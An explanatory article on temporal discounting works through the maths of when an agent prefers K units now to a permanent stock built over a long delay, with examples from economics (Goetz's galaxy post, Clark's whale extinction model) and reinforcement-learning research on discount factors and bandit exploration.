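# Temporal discounting and long-run goals: K units now or a permanent stock later

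## What does it mean for an agent to discount the future?

Temporal discounting means giving a benefit less weight the later it arrives. Economists use it to model saving and borrowing, psychologists to describe impatience in people and pigeons, and computer scientists to design agents that pursue reward over long periods. An agent that discounts usually has to choose between a small benefit soon and a larger one later. In an extreme case, it can have a few units of whatever it values now, or work for a very long time without any benefit and then have far more units permanently. Its choice depends on how fast its weights fall and on details of the offer that are easy to leave vague.

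### The discounted-utility model

An expected-utility maximiser assigns each possible outcome a number, its utility, and takes the action with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. When an outcome spans many periods, the agent also needs a rule for turning the sequence of good and bad periods into one number. The standard rule comes from a 1937 article by the economist Paul Samuelson.

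Earlier economists had explained people's choices over time with a long list of motives, among them self-restraint, the uncertainty of life, concern for one's heirs and even fashion. Samuelson packed all of these into a single parameter, as Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, recount. In their notation, lightly adapted, the value of a sequence is

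U = u₀ + D(1)·u₁ + D(2)·u₂ + D(3)·u₃ + …, with D(t) = 1/(1 + ρ)^t.

Here u_t is the value the agent gets in period t, D is the discount function, which gives the weight on each delay, and ρ is the discount rate. The discount factor, γ = 1/(1 + ρ), is often easier to work with. It is the number below 1 by which the agent multiplies value for each period of delay, so D(t) = γ^t. A discount factor of 0.95 corresponds to a discount rate of about 5.3% per period.

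*Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) describes an agent that chooses among policies, which are rules that fix an action for every possible history. Because rewards can depend on chance, the agent works out each policy's expected reward at every date, multiplies it by the weight for that date and adds up the products. It then follows the policy with the largest total. Only the relative sizes of the weights matter, so doubling all of them doesn't change the ranking of policies.

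The weighted sum makes sense only if the u's measure *how much* better one period is than another. If they only ranked the periods, we could swap in other numbers that preserve the ranking but change which of two sequences has the higher sum. Samuelson knew this, and Fievet (2021), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, argues that his real aim was to measure utility, and that he brought in choices over time because they force people to compare differences in utility. Samuelson took the discount rate to be constant "for simplicity", and he called it "completely arbitrary" to suppose that people maximise such a sum. So the model's origin gives us no reason to think that a rational agent has to discount at a constant rate, or at all.

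The pattern of good and bad periods also affects the sum only through the weights. A thousand empty periods followed by large amounts can score exactly as well as a small, steady amount. The sum includes no extra penalty for a long run of empty periods and no bonus for a sequence that improves.

### How the weights fall

Samuelson's weights γ^t are **exponential** (many authors say geometric), which means they fall by the same proportion every period. **Hyperbolic** weights have the form 1/(1 + κt), where κ sets the steepness, and they fall by a smaller proportion each period. With κ = 0.05, the weight drops by 4.8% over the first period, but by only 0.8% between delays 100 and 101 and about 0.1% between 1,000 and 1,001.

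The **quasi-hyperbolic** version puts weight 1 on the present and βδ^t on every later period t, with β below 1. The weight drops sharply between now and the next period, then declines exponentially. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak proposed this version in 1968 to model how generations care about one another. Laibson's *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997) applied it to a single consumer at odds with her later selves, and named it.

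| Discount function | Delay 1 | Delay 10 | Delay 100 | Delay 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ = 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.0059 | 5.3 × 10⁻²³ |
| Exponential, γ = 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.000043 |
| Hyperbolic, κ = 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.020 |
| Hyperbolic, κ = 1 | 0.50 | 0.091 | 0.0099 | 0.0010 |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.6, δ = 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.000026 |

(The quasi-hyperbolic row uses the values that Laibson chose for his own illustration.)

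The exponential agent with γ = 0.95 and the hyperbolic agent with κ = 0.05 give almost the same weight to a reward one period away. At a delay of 1,000 periods, their weights differ by a factor of more than 10²⁰. The quasi-hyperbolic agent resembles the hyperbolic one only near the present; at long delays it behaves like any other exponential discounter. Choices about the distant future depend almost entirely on the tail of the discount function, and a function with "hyperbolic" in its name may not have a hyperbolic tail.

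Evidence about people doesn't settle which tail is realistic. In 1981 the economist Richard Thaler asked subjects how much money they would want later in place of $15 now. The median answers were $20 after a month, $50 after a year and $100 after ten years, which imply annual discount rates of 345%, 120% and 19%. An exponential discounter would have shown the same rate each time. But when Frederick and colleagues compared results across many studies and left out those with average delays of a year or less, the correlation between the delay and the discount factor was almost exactly zero. That looks more like one early drop in the discount rate than a true hyperbola. The longest delay in any study they list is 57 years, so if a period is a year, the right-hand column of the table is far outside the range those studies measured.

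An agent is time-consistent if it later carries out the plan it originally judged best, provided nothing unexpected happens. Samuelson remarked that his agent, which discounts at a constant rate, has this property. In the 1950s, Robert Strotz showed that exponential discount weights are the only weights depending solely on delay that guarantee it.

### The effective horizon

An exponential discounter gives every future period a positive weight, so it has no strict planning limit. It does have an effective horizon, which *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) defines as the number of periods needed to cover half of the agent's remaining discount weight.

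The calculation is short. All the weights from now on add up to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is 20 when γ = 0.95. The weights from delay h onwards add up to γ^h/(1 − γ). The share of the total that lies at delay h or later is therefore just γ^h, and setting γ^h = ½ gives

h = ln 2 / ln(1/γ).

The effective horizon is 0.693/0.0513, or about 13.5 periods, for γ = 0.95, and about 69 periods for γ = 0.99. The formula doesn't depend on the current date, so an exponential discounter looks just as far ahead at period 10,000 as at period 0. The quasi-hyperbolic agent in the table has an effective horizon of about 68 periods, nearly the same as that of an exponential agent with γ = 0.99, because its one sharp drop reduces the weights of all later periods by the same factor. The formula doesn't work for the hyperbolic agents because their weights add up to infinity, so there is no point at which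 half the total has accumulated.

Hutter says that an agent with γ = 0.95 in practice plans no more than about 10 to 20 steps ahead. This is a rule of thumb, since a large enough prize beyond the horizon can still change a decision, but the prize has to double for every further 13.5 periods of delay. Hutter also observes that for any horizon, some task needs a longer one. For example, looking ahead five moves is enough for noughts and crosses but far too few for chess.

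### Other reasons to want units early

An agent can prefer early units without caring about time itself, because later units may be less certain or less useful. Frederick and colleagues use "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a later consequence, and "time preference" only for preferring immediate utility to delayed utility. Pure time preference means valuing something less only because it comes later.

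Of the things that resemble time preference, risk is the hardest to distinguish from it. Suppose an agent has no time preference but faces a 5% chance in every period of ceasing to exist, after which nothing counts for it. It survives t periods with probability 0.95^t, so it multiplies the value at delay t by 0.95^t. It therefore makes exactly the same choices as an immortal agent with γ = 0.95. Lattimore and Hutter give this as one justification for exponential weights, and add that these weights also model a fixed interest rate.

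Even a patient agent can prefer early units if they earn interest, because it can invest them and have more later. Someone who takes $100 now over $200 in ten years may simply expect to invest the $100 at more than 7.2% a year and end up with more than $200.

Growth matters because of diminishing marginal utility, which means that each extra unit adds less than the one before. So an agent that expects to be richer later gains less from a unit then than from a unit now. The economist Irving Fisher removed this effect by looking at the rate at which a person trades this year's consumption for next year's when she has the same amount in both. Any impatience that remains is pure time preference.

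Studies that try to measure discount rates usually combine many different considerations into one number. Their estimates range from −6% a year to infinity, and Frederick and colleagues attribute part of that spread to this practice.

The distinction matters for an agent because the reasons respond to different things. Better protection lowers a risk of loss, and a unit that nobody can invest earns no interest. Pure time preference stays the same through all such changes. (Whether an agent *should* have any is an old dispute in ethics and economics.)

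### K units now, or a permanent stock later

In period 0, the agent can either take K units or start building a permanent stock. Building takes D periods and yields nothing during that time. From period D onwards, the agent has a stock of S units, all of which count in every period, forever.

As a running example, let K = 1, S = 100 and D = 1,000, and let the agent discount exponentially with γ = 0.95. To isolate pure time preference, assume also that the agent cannot invest its units, that the hundredth unit in a period is worth as much as the first, and that nothing ever destroys the stock. The delay is then about 74 effective horizons long. According to the table, the 100 units that the builder has in period 1,000 are worth 5.3 × 10⁻²¹ of a unit in period 0. The stock also counts in every later period, so its full value is higher.

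"K units now" sounds precise, but it can describe three different offers.

- **One-off units** count in a single period and are then gone, as a meal counts on the evening when someone eats it. One such unit is worth 1.
- **Lasting units** count in every period from now on, as a statue does for as long as it stands. One lasting unit is worth 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 20 to the agent in the example.
- **A returning offer** gives the agent K one-off units in any period in which it is not building, and then puts the same choice to it again.

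An agent that accepts the returning offer every time gets the same stream, worth 20, as the owner of a lasting unit. But it has to choose again each period, while the owner chooses only once. Taking the unit today doesn't commit the agent to taking it tomorrow, so it can always intend to start building next period.

For the one-off and lasting units, we also have to specify whether taking them rules out the stock. If it doesn't, the agent can take K and start building the stock one period later, so it faces little conflict between the two. K and the stock therefore have to be mutually exclusive.

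The builder also gives up only a single unit when the alternative is one-off units, but one unit per period for 1,000 periods when the units last or the offer returns. Without discounting, even the larger sacrifice would be worthwhile, because once the stock exists, the builder gains 99 units per period on its rival and makes up the lost 1,000 within 11 periods.

### Reaching a goal and choosing it

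The permanent stock is a finite-horizon goal in the sense that an agent can reach it in finitely many steps, here 1,000. In work on decision-making, "finite horizon" more often describes an agent that ignores everything beyond a certain number of steps or after a fixed date. The agent here looks ahead without limit, and the benefits of the stock never end.

Depending on how it discounts, an agent may never complete even a finite path to a reward. In an example from Lattimore and Hutter, an agent can stop at any step and collect a reward, or move on to a slightly larger one. The rewards are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, and so on. An agent that cares only about the current step and the next always prefers to move on and collect at the next step. When it gets there, it prefers to move on again, so it never collects a reward, even though one is always a single action away. An exponential discounter does stop.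 With γ = 0.95, it moves on three times and then collects 4/5.

Whether the agent can reach the permanent stock depends on the number of steps and on what the world allows. Whether it ever chooses to take those steps is therefore a separate question, which depends on its discount function and on which of the three offers it keeps accepting or turning down along the way.

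## When are K units now worth more than a permanent stock later?

Suppose the agent chooses between K units and the permanent stock once, in period 0, and can never go back on its choice. With exponential weights, we only have to add up two streams and compare the totals. (The returning offer is a harder case, because the agent can keep changing course.)

### The break-even conditions

The stock counts with weight γ^D in period D, with weight γ^(D+1) in the next period, and so on. Its value in period 0 is therefore

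Sγ^D + Sγ^(D+1) + Sγ^(D+2) + … = Sγ^D·(1 + γ + γ² + …) = Sγ^D/(1 − γ).

K one-off units are worth exactly K, so the agent takes them if

K > Sγ^D/(1 − γ).

K lasting units are themselves a permanent stock, but without the delay, so they are worth K/(1 − γ). The factor 1/(1 − γ) now appears on both sides and cancels. The agent takes lasting units if

K > Sγ^D.

For S = 100 and γ = 0.95, the two conditions give these thresholds:

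| Delay D | One-off units win if K exceeds | Lasting units win if K exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 100 |
| 50 | 154 | 7.7 |
| 100 | 11.8 | 0.59 |
| 200 | 0.070 | 0.0035 |
| 1,000 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 5.3 × 10⁻²¹ |

With a delay of 50 periods, the agent gives up the stock only for more than 154 one-off units, which is more than the stock provides in any period. With a delay of 200 periods, it gives up the stock for a tenth of a unit. In the running example, where D = 1,000 and K = 1, the one unit is worth nearly 10¹⁹ times as much to the agent as the stock.

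We can also fix K at 1 and ask how long a delay the agent will accept. Solving the first condition for D shows that it builds as long as

D < ln(S/(K(1 − γ))) / ln(1/γ),

which comes to 148 periods. Against a lasting unit, the factor (1 − γ) drops out and the limit is 89 periods. So for any delay from 90 to 148 periods, the agent builds if the unit on offer is a meal and takes the unit if it is a statue.

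When D = 1,000, the agent would build if the stock were vastly larger or if the agent were slightly more patient. S would have to rise from 100 to about 9.4 × 10²⁰ to beat even a one-off unit, whereas a discount factor of 0.9908 would be enough with S still at 100. Beating a lasting unit would take a discount factor of 0.9954. A small change in γ has such a large effect because γ is raised to the 1,000th power in the value of the stock, while S only multiplies it.

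In this range, a small change in the discount factor can change the agent's choice. At γ = 0.99, the stock is worth 0.43 of a one-off unit, so the agent still takes the unit. At γ = 0.995, the stock is worth 133 one-off units, so the agent builds it if the alternative is a single one-off unit. But a lasting unit is then worth 200 one-off units, so the agent prefers the lasting unit to the stock.

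### The latest date at which a capped prize matters

Until now we have put no limit on S, so for any delay, some finite stock is large enough to make the agent build. This is no longer true if there is a limit on the value of a single period.

Call the limit M. It could come from the agent's utility function, if extra units eventually add almost nothing, or from physics, if only so many units fit into the space the agent can reach. The best prize that could possibly start at date T is then worth M in every period from T onwards, or Mγ^T/(1 − γ) in total. K one-off units now are worth more than that if

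T > ln(M/(K(1 − γ))) / ln(1/γ).

No prize that starts after this date can outweigh K, whatever it consists of.

If K = 1 and a period can hold at most the running example's 100 units, the last date is period 148, as before. Raising the cap, M, changes the date little because the date depends on the logarithm of M. Each tenfold increase makes it only 45 periods later. With a cap of a million, the last date is about period 328, and with a cap of a trillion, it is about period 597. If each of the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe could be worth one unit in every period, the date would be about period 3,650.

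### A prize that keeps growing

Value per period might also keep growing without ever reaching a cap. The outcome then depends on the kind of growth. Suppose value grows as a polynomial, such as t² or t³, where t is the number of periods so far. The discounted value of period t is then tⁿγ^t for some power n, and moving to the next period multiplies it by

γ(1 + 1/t)ⁿ.

As t increases, the bracket shrinks towards 1, so the whole factor approaches γ. If γ = 0.95, each late period therefore counts for nearly 5% less than the one before. With quadratic growth, the discounted value rises until about period 39 and then falls. With t¹⁰, it rises until about period 195. Raising the power delays the peak, but the discounted value still eventually falls, and the sum over all periods is finite for any power.

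Polynomial growth still helps the builder. If the stock is 100 units in period D, 400 in the next period, 900 in the one after, and so on through the squares, it is worth 780 times as much to the agent as a constant stock of 100. That makes up for only 130 periods of extra delay, but the builder in the running example has to wait 1,000.

Exponential growth is the exception. If value grew forever by more than 1/γ − 1 per period (about 5.3% here), each period's discounted value would be larger than the last, and the sum would be infinite.

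### A civilisation spreading through the galaxy

In *Rationalists don't care about the future*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Phil Goetz argues that a discounting agent has no reason to care about the far future, because its weights shrink exponentially while the value it can reach grows only polynomially. He imagines a civilisation that starts at the centre of our galaxy and spreads at the speed of light. It extracts as much value as physics allows from each star it reaches, immediately and forever. He chose these assumptions to favour the future, since a slower start or exhausted stars would make later years count for less.

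Goetz treats the galaxy as a flat disc, 100,000 light years across, with 100 billion stars whose density falls steadily from the centre to zero at the rim. After t years, the civilisation has reached about 120t² stars. (Goetz drops a small negative term in t³, again in favour of the future.) Value per year is proportional to the number of stars reached. Goetz halves the weight on value every ten years, because investments have roughly doubled in that time. The weight at year t is e^(−at), with a = (ln 2)/10, or about 0.069.

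The total value over all time is the integral of 120t²e^(−at), which comes to 240/a³, or about 720,700. The share of it that falls within the first T years is

1 − e^(−aT)·(1 + aT + (aT)²/2).

For T = 10, this is 3.3%. The post reverses this by assigning 3.3% to everything after the first ten years, which leaves 96.7% for the first ten.

Goetz integrates the expression correctly but makes a mistake in the last step. He gives 6,006 for the total and 5,805 for the first ten years. (Both numbers leave out the factor of 120, which doesn't affect the ratio.) But 5,805 is the integral from year ten to infinity, so the first ten years come to 6,006 minus 5,805, or about 200.

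A commenter worked out the right figures, 24,008 out of 720,667, and Goetz rejected them. He argued that if the weight halves every ten years, about half of the total should fall within the first ten. That would be true if the civilisation always had the same number of stars. But in his model, the number of stars grows ninefold between year 10 and year 30, from 12,000 to 108,000, while the weight falls only to a quarter of its year-10 value.

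On the corrected figures, discounted value per year peaks around year 29. Half of the total value comes in the first 39 years, and 99% in about the first 121 years.

Much of Goetz's argument still holds after the correction. By year 121 the civilisation has reached fewer than two million stars, so more than 99.99% of the galaxy contributes only the last 1% of the value. Everything after year 1,000 contributes about 2 × 10⁻²⁷ of the total. Letting the civilisation spread in three dimensions changes little. According to a comment on *The expected value of the long term future*, a civilisation can grow no faster than the cube of time, because it expands like a sphere. With cubic growth and the same weights, 99% of the value falls within 145 years instead of 121.

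Goetz also concludes that such an agent "need not even consider expansion beyond our planet". This doesn't follow from his model. One star, used forever, is worth 1/a, or about 14, while expansion is worth 720,700 on the same scale, so an agent that believed the model would want to leave as soon as possible.

More realistic numbers do restore his conclusion, though. The flat disc puts 12,000 stars within the first ten light years, where the Sun has about a dozen neighbours. With the real density of stars around the Sun, about 0.004 per cubic light year, expansion at light speed is worth about 300 times as much as the home star, rather than 50,000 times. If the first ships also need a century of preparation, the value of expansion halves ten more times, to about 0.3 times that of the home star. So whether this agent expands to other stars depends mostly on how soon it can start.

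The ten-year figure does hold in another version of the model. If minds run 100 times faster than ours and discount by the time they experience, the weight halves about every five weeks. Everything after the first ten years then contributes about 2 × 10⁻²⁷ of the total, and here the commenter and Goetz agree. Another commenter pointed out that such an agent could have itself frozen while others did the colonising, then wake up to the prize without having discounted it for the time spent frozen.

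The weakest part of Goetz's argument is the source of his discount rate, which he takes from returns on investment. Several commenters objected that these returns needn't reflect a time preference, since even a patient agent prefers early units that it can invest. That reason to discount lasts only as long as the market keeps growing exponentially, yet Goetz himself assumes that physics will eventually limit growth to a polynomial rate. His weights can keep halving forever only if the agent has a pure time preference, and investment returns don't show that it has one.

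### Fish now or fish forever

Anyone who harvests a living population faces the same choice without the delay, because the permanent stock already exists and taking everything now destroys it. Suppose the owner of a lake can catch all 1,000 fish this year or 30 fish a year forever, starting this year. The yearly catch is worth 30/(1 − γ), which equals 1,000 when γ = 0.97. An owner with γ = 0.95 values it at 600 fish and empties the lake, while an owner with γ = 0.99 values it at 3,000 fish and catches 30 a year.

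In 1973 Colin Clark, a mathematician at the University of British Columbia, published a more realistic version for whales in two papers, *Profit Maximization and the Extinction of Animal Species* and *The Economics of Overexploitation*. He showed that even a single owner of the whole population may maximise the discounted value of all future profits by killing every animal. Economists had usually explained overfishing by the lack of an owner, because a fisher who leaves a fish in the sea leaves it for someone else. According to Swanson (1994), in *The Economics of Extinction Revisited and Revised*, Clark's model was the first economic model of species extinction, and it has framed most of the work since.

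Clark's result holds only if an animal sells for more than it costs to catch, even when hardly any are left, and the interest rate is high compared with the rate at which the animals breed. Struben, in *Decision rules and assumptions in overexploitation of renewable resources*, quotes Clark's rule of thumb that the discount rate must be more than twice the population's maximum reproductive rate. For animals that breed once a year, the exact condition is that 1 plus the interest rate exceeds the square of the population's maximum yearly growth factor. Clark put the growth of blue whales at about 10% a year, which gives a growth factor of 1.1. Its square is 1.21, so killing all the whales maximises profit at any interest rate above 21%.

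The growth factor is squared because sparing a whale can increase both the number of whales and the profit on each one. If the owner spares one more whale this year, they lose this year's profit on it but have up to 1.1 whales in its place next year. A larger population is also easier to find, so each whale costs less to catch. On Clark's assumptions about costs, the profit per whale rises at most in proportion to the population, which gives another factor of up to 1.1. Sparing the whale therefore returns at most 1.21 times the profit the owner gave up, so any investment that pays more than 21% a year earns more.

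Popular accounts often make the condition sound easier to meet. In *The price of whales*, the science writer Cherfas, who says he is oversimplifying, sums up Clark's point by saying that money multiplies faster than whales, so a whaler does best to kill all he can and invest the proceeds. This would put the threshold at 10%, which is right only if the last whale costs no more to catch than the first. Between 10% and 21%, the answer depends on how costs rise as whales become scarce. That matters for Clark's example because 21% a year is a very high return to expect indefinitely.

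Extinction can be profitable even for a patient whale owner, who can invest the money from the whales in something that grows faster than they do. Clark assumes the price of a whale stays constant. If the price rises as whales become rarer, a living whale gains value from the market as well as from breeding, so the interest rate has to be higher before extinction pays.

The condition on costs may matter even more than the interest rate. Sinn (1982), in *The Economic Theory of Species Extinction*, looks at fish that scatter over the whole ocean. As their numbers fall, each fisher catches less, so the cost per fish rises without limit. Once it exceeds the price, the owner stops fishing, however slowly the species breeds. For example, suppose the catch per worker is proportional to the number of fish, and a worker in a full ocean catches ten times as much as it takes to cover the wage. Fishing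 then stops by the time a tenth of the fish are left. Species that stay in dense shoals, such as the Peruvian anchovy, don't have this protection, because the last shoal can be nearly as easy to catch as the first.

The initial population size matters too. Cropper and colleagues (1979), in *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, dropped the assumption that the owner's benefit is proportional to the catch. They found that an interest rate above the species' growth potential then makes extinction optimal only if the initial population is small.

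Low discount rates don't always save a small population either. Many species die out once their numbers fall below some minimum. *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources* (Cropper, 1988) shows that the owner of such a species does best to harvest a small enough population to extinction at any discount rate. The simplest case is a population already below the minimum. It will disappear whatever the owner does, so even a perfectly patient owner gains nothing by leaving animals unharvested.

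## If the choice returns every period, does the agent ever build the stock?

Suppose the offer returns every period, and the agent knows it will. Each period, the agent either takes K one-off units or does one of the D periods of work needed to build the stock. It can stop working at any time without losing its progress.

### The same comparison every period

An agent that always takes the units gets the same stream as the owner of K lasting units, so the condition from that case carries over. Building without a break is better if

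Sγ^D > K.

There are also plans in between. If the agent takes units for n periods and then builds, it gets

(1 − γⁿ)·K/(1 − γ) + γⁿ·Sγ^D/(1 − γ).

The value of starting later is a weighted average of the values of starting now and never starting, so it can't be higher than both. Pausing partway through doesn't help either, because the stock is closer by then and a delay loses more value. The best plan is therefore either to start now or never to start.

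Putting the stock off by one period reduces its value by the fraction 1 − γ, a loss of Sγ^D, and gives the agent K units in return. If K is larger than Sγ^D, the agent does better by putting the stock off. Next period the stock is still D periods away, the offer is still K, and exponential discounting treats a delay of D periods the same way at any date, so the agent puts the stock off again. An agent that refuses to build once will therefore refuse forever unless the terms change.

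An exponential discounter that refuses never planned to start, and its later choices carry out what it judged best in period 0. It therefore isn't procrastinating, unlike agents with some other discount functions, which always plan to start soon and never do. Tannira and Bettencourt make a more general version of this point in *Why wait?* (2026). If a reward grows at a constant rate while the agent waits, and the agent discounts at a constant rate, the comparison between the two rates is the same at every date, so the agent's preference never reverses.

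### The critical delay and the critical discount factor

Solving the condition for D gives the longest delay that the agent will accept:

D < ln(S/K) / ln(1/γ).

For K = 1, S = 100 and γ = 0.95, the agent builds the stock only if the delay is at most 89 periods, the same limit as when the alternative was a lasting unit. At 89 periods, the stock is worth 20.8 and the stream of single units is worth 20. At 90 periods, the stock is worth 19.8, so the agent never builds it. If the single unit were offered only once, the agent would give it up for the stock at delays of up to 148 periods.

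The effective horizon, the delay over which an exponential weight halves, gives another way to get this number. Here it is about 13.5 periods. The discounted value of a stock of 100 units can halve about 6.6 times before it is worth no more per period than the single unit, so the longest delay at which the agent still builds is about 6.6 times 13.5, or 90 periods. So when the stock is 100 times larger than the offer, the agent builds only if its effective horizon is at least about 15% of the delay.

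We can also fix the delay and ask how patient the agent has to be. It builds if

γ > (K/S)^(1/D).

| Delay D | Critical discount factor | Effective horizon at that factor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.631 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 0.955 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 0.9954 | 151 |
| 10,000 | 0.99954 | 1,505 |

(These figures are for K = 1 and S = 100.)

The term "critical discount factor" comes from *Reward Tweaking* (2020), which defines it as the smallest discount factor at which the best plan for discounted reward is also the best plan for undiscounted total reward. Below that value, the best plan for discounted reward can be very bad for total reward.

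The running example, with D = 1,000 and γ = 0.95, is far below it. The agent takes 1 unit per period, so after 10,000 periods it has had 10,000 units. A builder would have had nothing for the first 1,000 periods and then 100 units in each of the next 9,000, or 900,000 in total. But under the agent's discounting, the single units are worth 20 and the stock is worth 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁹. These values are the same in every period, so the agent never builds the stock.

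Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017) simulated a small version of this choice in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*. At each step, their agent could take a reward of 4 and return to the start, or move on without a reward. Moving on for the sixth time in a row brought a reward of 1,000, and then the round began again. The agent knew all of this in advance.

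Over 200 steps, agents with a discount factor of 0.4 or less always took the small reward and collected 792 in total. Agents with a discount factor of 0.6 or more always pursued the large one and collected 33,000. At 0.5, the agent wavered between the two. Lamont and colleagues attribute this to its planning method, which samples possible futures and so only approximates their value. By exact calculation, the switch should come at around 0.4. They also checked whether each action matched the plan from the step before and found no mismatch at any exponential discount factor.

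### An agent that starts also finishes

After the agent works for one period, the remaining delay is D − 1. The stock is then worth Sγ^(D−1)/(1 − γ), which is more than before, while the value of the stream of single units is unchanged. So if building was better in period 0, it is better by a wider margin in period 1.

The temptation to stop is strongest at the start. With γ = 0.95 and a delay of 89 periods, the agent initially values the stock at 20.8, only slightly more than the 20 units it could take now. The stock's value rises to 35 after 10 periods of work, 271 after 50, and 2,000 on completion.

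This holds only as long as the terms stay the same. Suppose the agent in the running example has no units on offer for a while, so it works on the stock. If the offer unexpectedly returns after 900 periods, with 100 periods of work left, the agent abandons the stock for good. If the offer returns after 911 periods, the agent finishes the stock. The work already done matters only because it shortens the remaining delay.

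The work also has to have a fixed end. Suppose the agent can keep enlarging the stock before using any of it, and each extra period of work makes the stock 6% larger. An agent with γ = 0.95 always gains by working one more period, since 1.06 × 0.95 is slightly more than 1, so it never uses the stock. Tannira and Bettencourt observe that if an agent facing constant rates chooses to wait at the start, it waits forever. If the reward instead grows by a fixed amount each period, its percentage growth slows, and there is a best time to collect it. They find that this time is after 20 periods when the discount rate is 5% per period.

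### Unreachable and unchosen

If an agent never builds the stock, an observer may not be able to tell whether building it was impossible or the agent never chose to.

In the running example, the stock is always within reach, because 1,000 periods of work would complete it whether the agent starts in period 0 or period one million. But if a flood washed away all unfinished work every 500 periods, no policy would lead to the stock, and even a perfectly patient agent would fail to build it. To tell the two cases apart, we can change only the discount factor and keep the world as it is. If a more patient agent would build the stock, then the goal was reachable and the original agent didn't choose it.

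A goal the agent doesn't choose can also become unreachable. If the building site disappears in period 5,000, the agent has about 4,000 periods in which it could start in time. The approaching deadline doesn't change its choice, because a plan that was worth less than the single units in period 0 is still worth less in period 3,999.

*Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Denis, 2019), a preprint marked as work in progress, studies problems with the same structure. An agent can stay where it is and collect a tiny reward every period, or walk a long way without reward to a place where it can collect a large one every period. Denis requires that the agent can get from any state to any other in a finite number of steps on average, so the large reward is always reachable. If the large reward is 1, the small one is ε and the walk takes H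 steps, staying is better exactly when ε > γ^H. Setting ε = K/S and H = D gives the condition for refusing to build.

The agent in the running example stays because taking the units is better by its own weights, whether or not those weights are reasonable. Denis finds it hard to see why a rational agent with full knowledge of its situation would stay, "aside from laziness", but this agent doesn't mind effort. If there were no units on offer, it would work for 1,000 periods to get a stock that it values at 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁹, because that is more than zero.

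Several changes would make it start building, even with its discount factor still at 0.95:

- **A shorter delay.** The remaining work has to fall to 89 periods, so someone else would have to do the first 911.
- **A larger stock.** S has to exceed 1.9 × 10²² units per period, 20 times as much as it takes to beat one single unit.
- **A smaller offer, or none.** K has to fall below 5.3 × 10⁻²¹ units per period. Anything above that keeps the agent from building.
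- **Pay for the work itself.** If the delay were 100 periods, 0.41 units for each period of work would be enough. With a delay of 1,000 periods, the pay has to be almost exactly one unit, so the agent gives up practically nothing by building.

*Reward Tweaking* proposes something close to the last of these for training artificial agents. Current training methods often work badly with discount factors close to 1, so the paper keeps a lower one and looks for new rewards that lead the short-sighted agent to maximise the total of the original rewards. Somebody then has to work out which steps to reward, and that takes the foresight the agent lacks.

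### No discount factor is high enough for every task

Giving the agent a very high discount factor from the start doesn't avoid the problem. Hutter remarked that some task always needs a longer horizon, and the permanent stock makes this easy to prove. For any discount factor γ below 1, the agent never builds the stock if the delay is longer than ln(S/K) / ln(1/γ) periods. An agent with γ = 0.999999 has an effective horizon of about 693,000 periods, but it never builds a stock of 100 units that takes 4.7 million periods.

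For any given task, we can find a discount factor high enough that the agent builds the stock, but no single discount factor is high enough for every task.

Denis shows that choosing a high enough discount factor requires knowing the length of the walk and the size of both rewards. If any one of these is unknown, then for every discount factor there is some value of the unknown that makes the agent stay with the small reward. Yet according to Denis, people who build such agents usually give no reason for their choice of discount factor and most often set it at around 0.9. At 0.9, an agent offered 1 unit per period would build a stock of 100 only if building it took 43 periods or fewer.

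A discount factor just above the critical value may not be enough in practice, because the two plans are almost equally good and a small error can reverse their order. Denis tested this with a learning algorithm that stops once its estimates are probably within a set tolerance. With a discount factor less than 10⁻¹⁰ above the critical value, the algorithm chose the small reward in all five runs, after about 26 billion steps on average. With a slightly higher factor, 0.85, it chose the large reward in all five runs, even though the tolerance was twice as wide.

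### A learner that stops testing

So far the agent has known exactly what the stock is worth. An agent that has to learn this by trial can get stuck in a different way. The standard model is a *bandit problem*, in which the agent picks one of several options each period and learns about an option only by using it. Hutter cites a classic result that for any discount factor below 1, an agent that makes the best possible use of its evidence can still keep choosing a worse option forever.

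This small example has one known option and is a version of a problem that *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) traces to a 1956 paper by the mathematician Richard Bellman. The old option pays 0.5 units every period. The new option pays 1 unit 80% of the time if it is good and 20% of the time if it is bad, and otherwise pays nothing. The agent initially thinks the new option is equally likely to be good or bad.

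Suppose one more try would tell the agent for certain whether the new option is good or bad, an assumption that favors trying again. If the option is good, the agent gains an average of 0.3 units per period from now on, worth 0.3/(1 − γ). If it is bad, the agent loses 0.3 units once. So another try can be worthwhile only if the odds that the option is good are higher than 1 − γ, which is 1 to 20 for γ = 0.95.

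Each failure divides the odds that the new option is good by four, because a bad option fails four times as often as a good one. After three failures in a row, the odds have fallen from 1:1 to 1:64, and the agent goes back to the old option. It then gets no new evidence, so the odds stay at 1:64. A good option fails its first three tries with probability 0.2³, or 0.8%, so in at least that share of the cases where the new option is good, the agent takes 0.5 units per period forever when it could have averaged 0.8.

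A more patient agent makes this mistake less often. With γ = 0.99, it may give up on an option only after four failures at the start, and with γ = 0.999, only after five. A good option has a 0.16% chance of starting with four failures and a 0.032% chance of starting with five. These chances shrink towards zero as γ approaches 1 but never reach it.

Francetich and Kreps (2019), in *Choosing a Good Toolkit, II*, study a harder version in which the agent picks a set of options at once, like a manager who can judge candidates only by hiring them. They prove that trying everything in periods 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and otherwise using whatever looks best, eventually identifies the truth with certainty. The tests become so rare that the average payoff approaches the best possible. But an agent with a fixed discount factor may have good reason not to follow this schedule, because once the odds of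 finding something better are low enough, the agent expects to lose more from the next test than it gains. They also show that as the discount factor approaches 1, the value the agent can achieve approaches the value of knowing the truth from the start.

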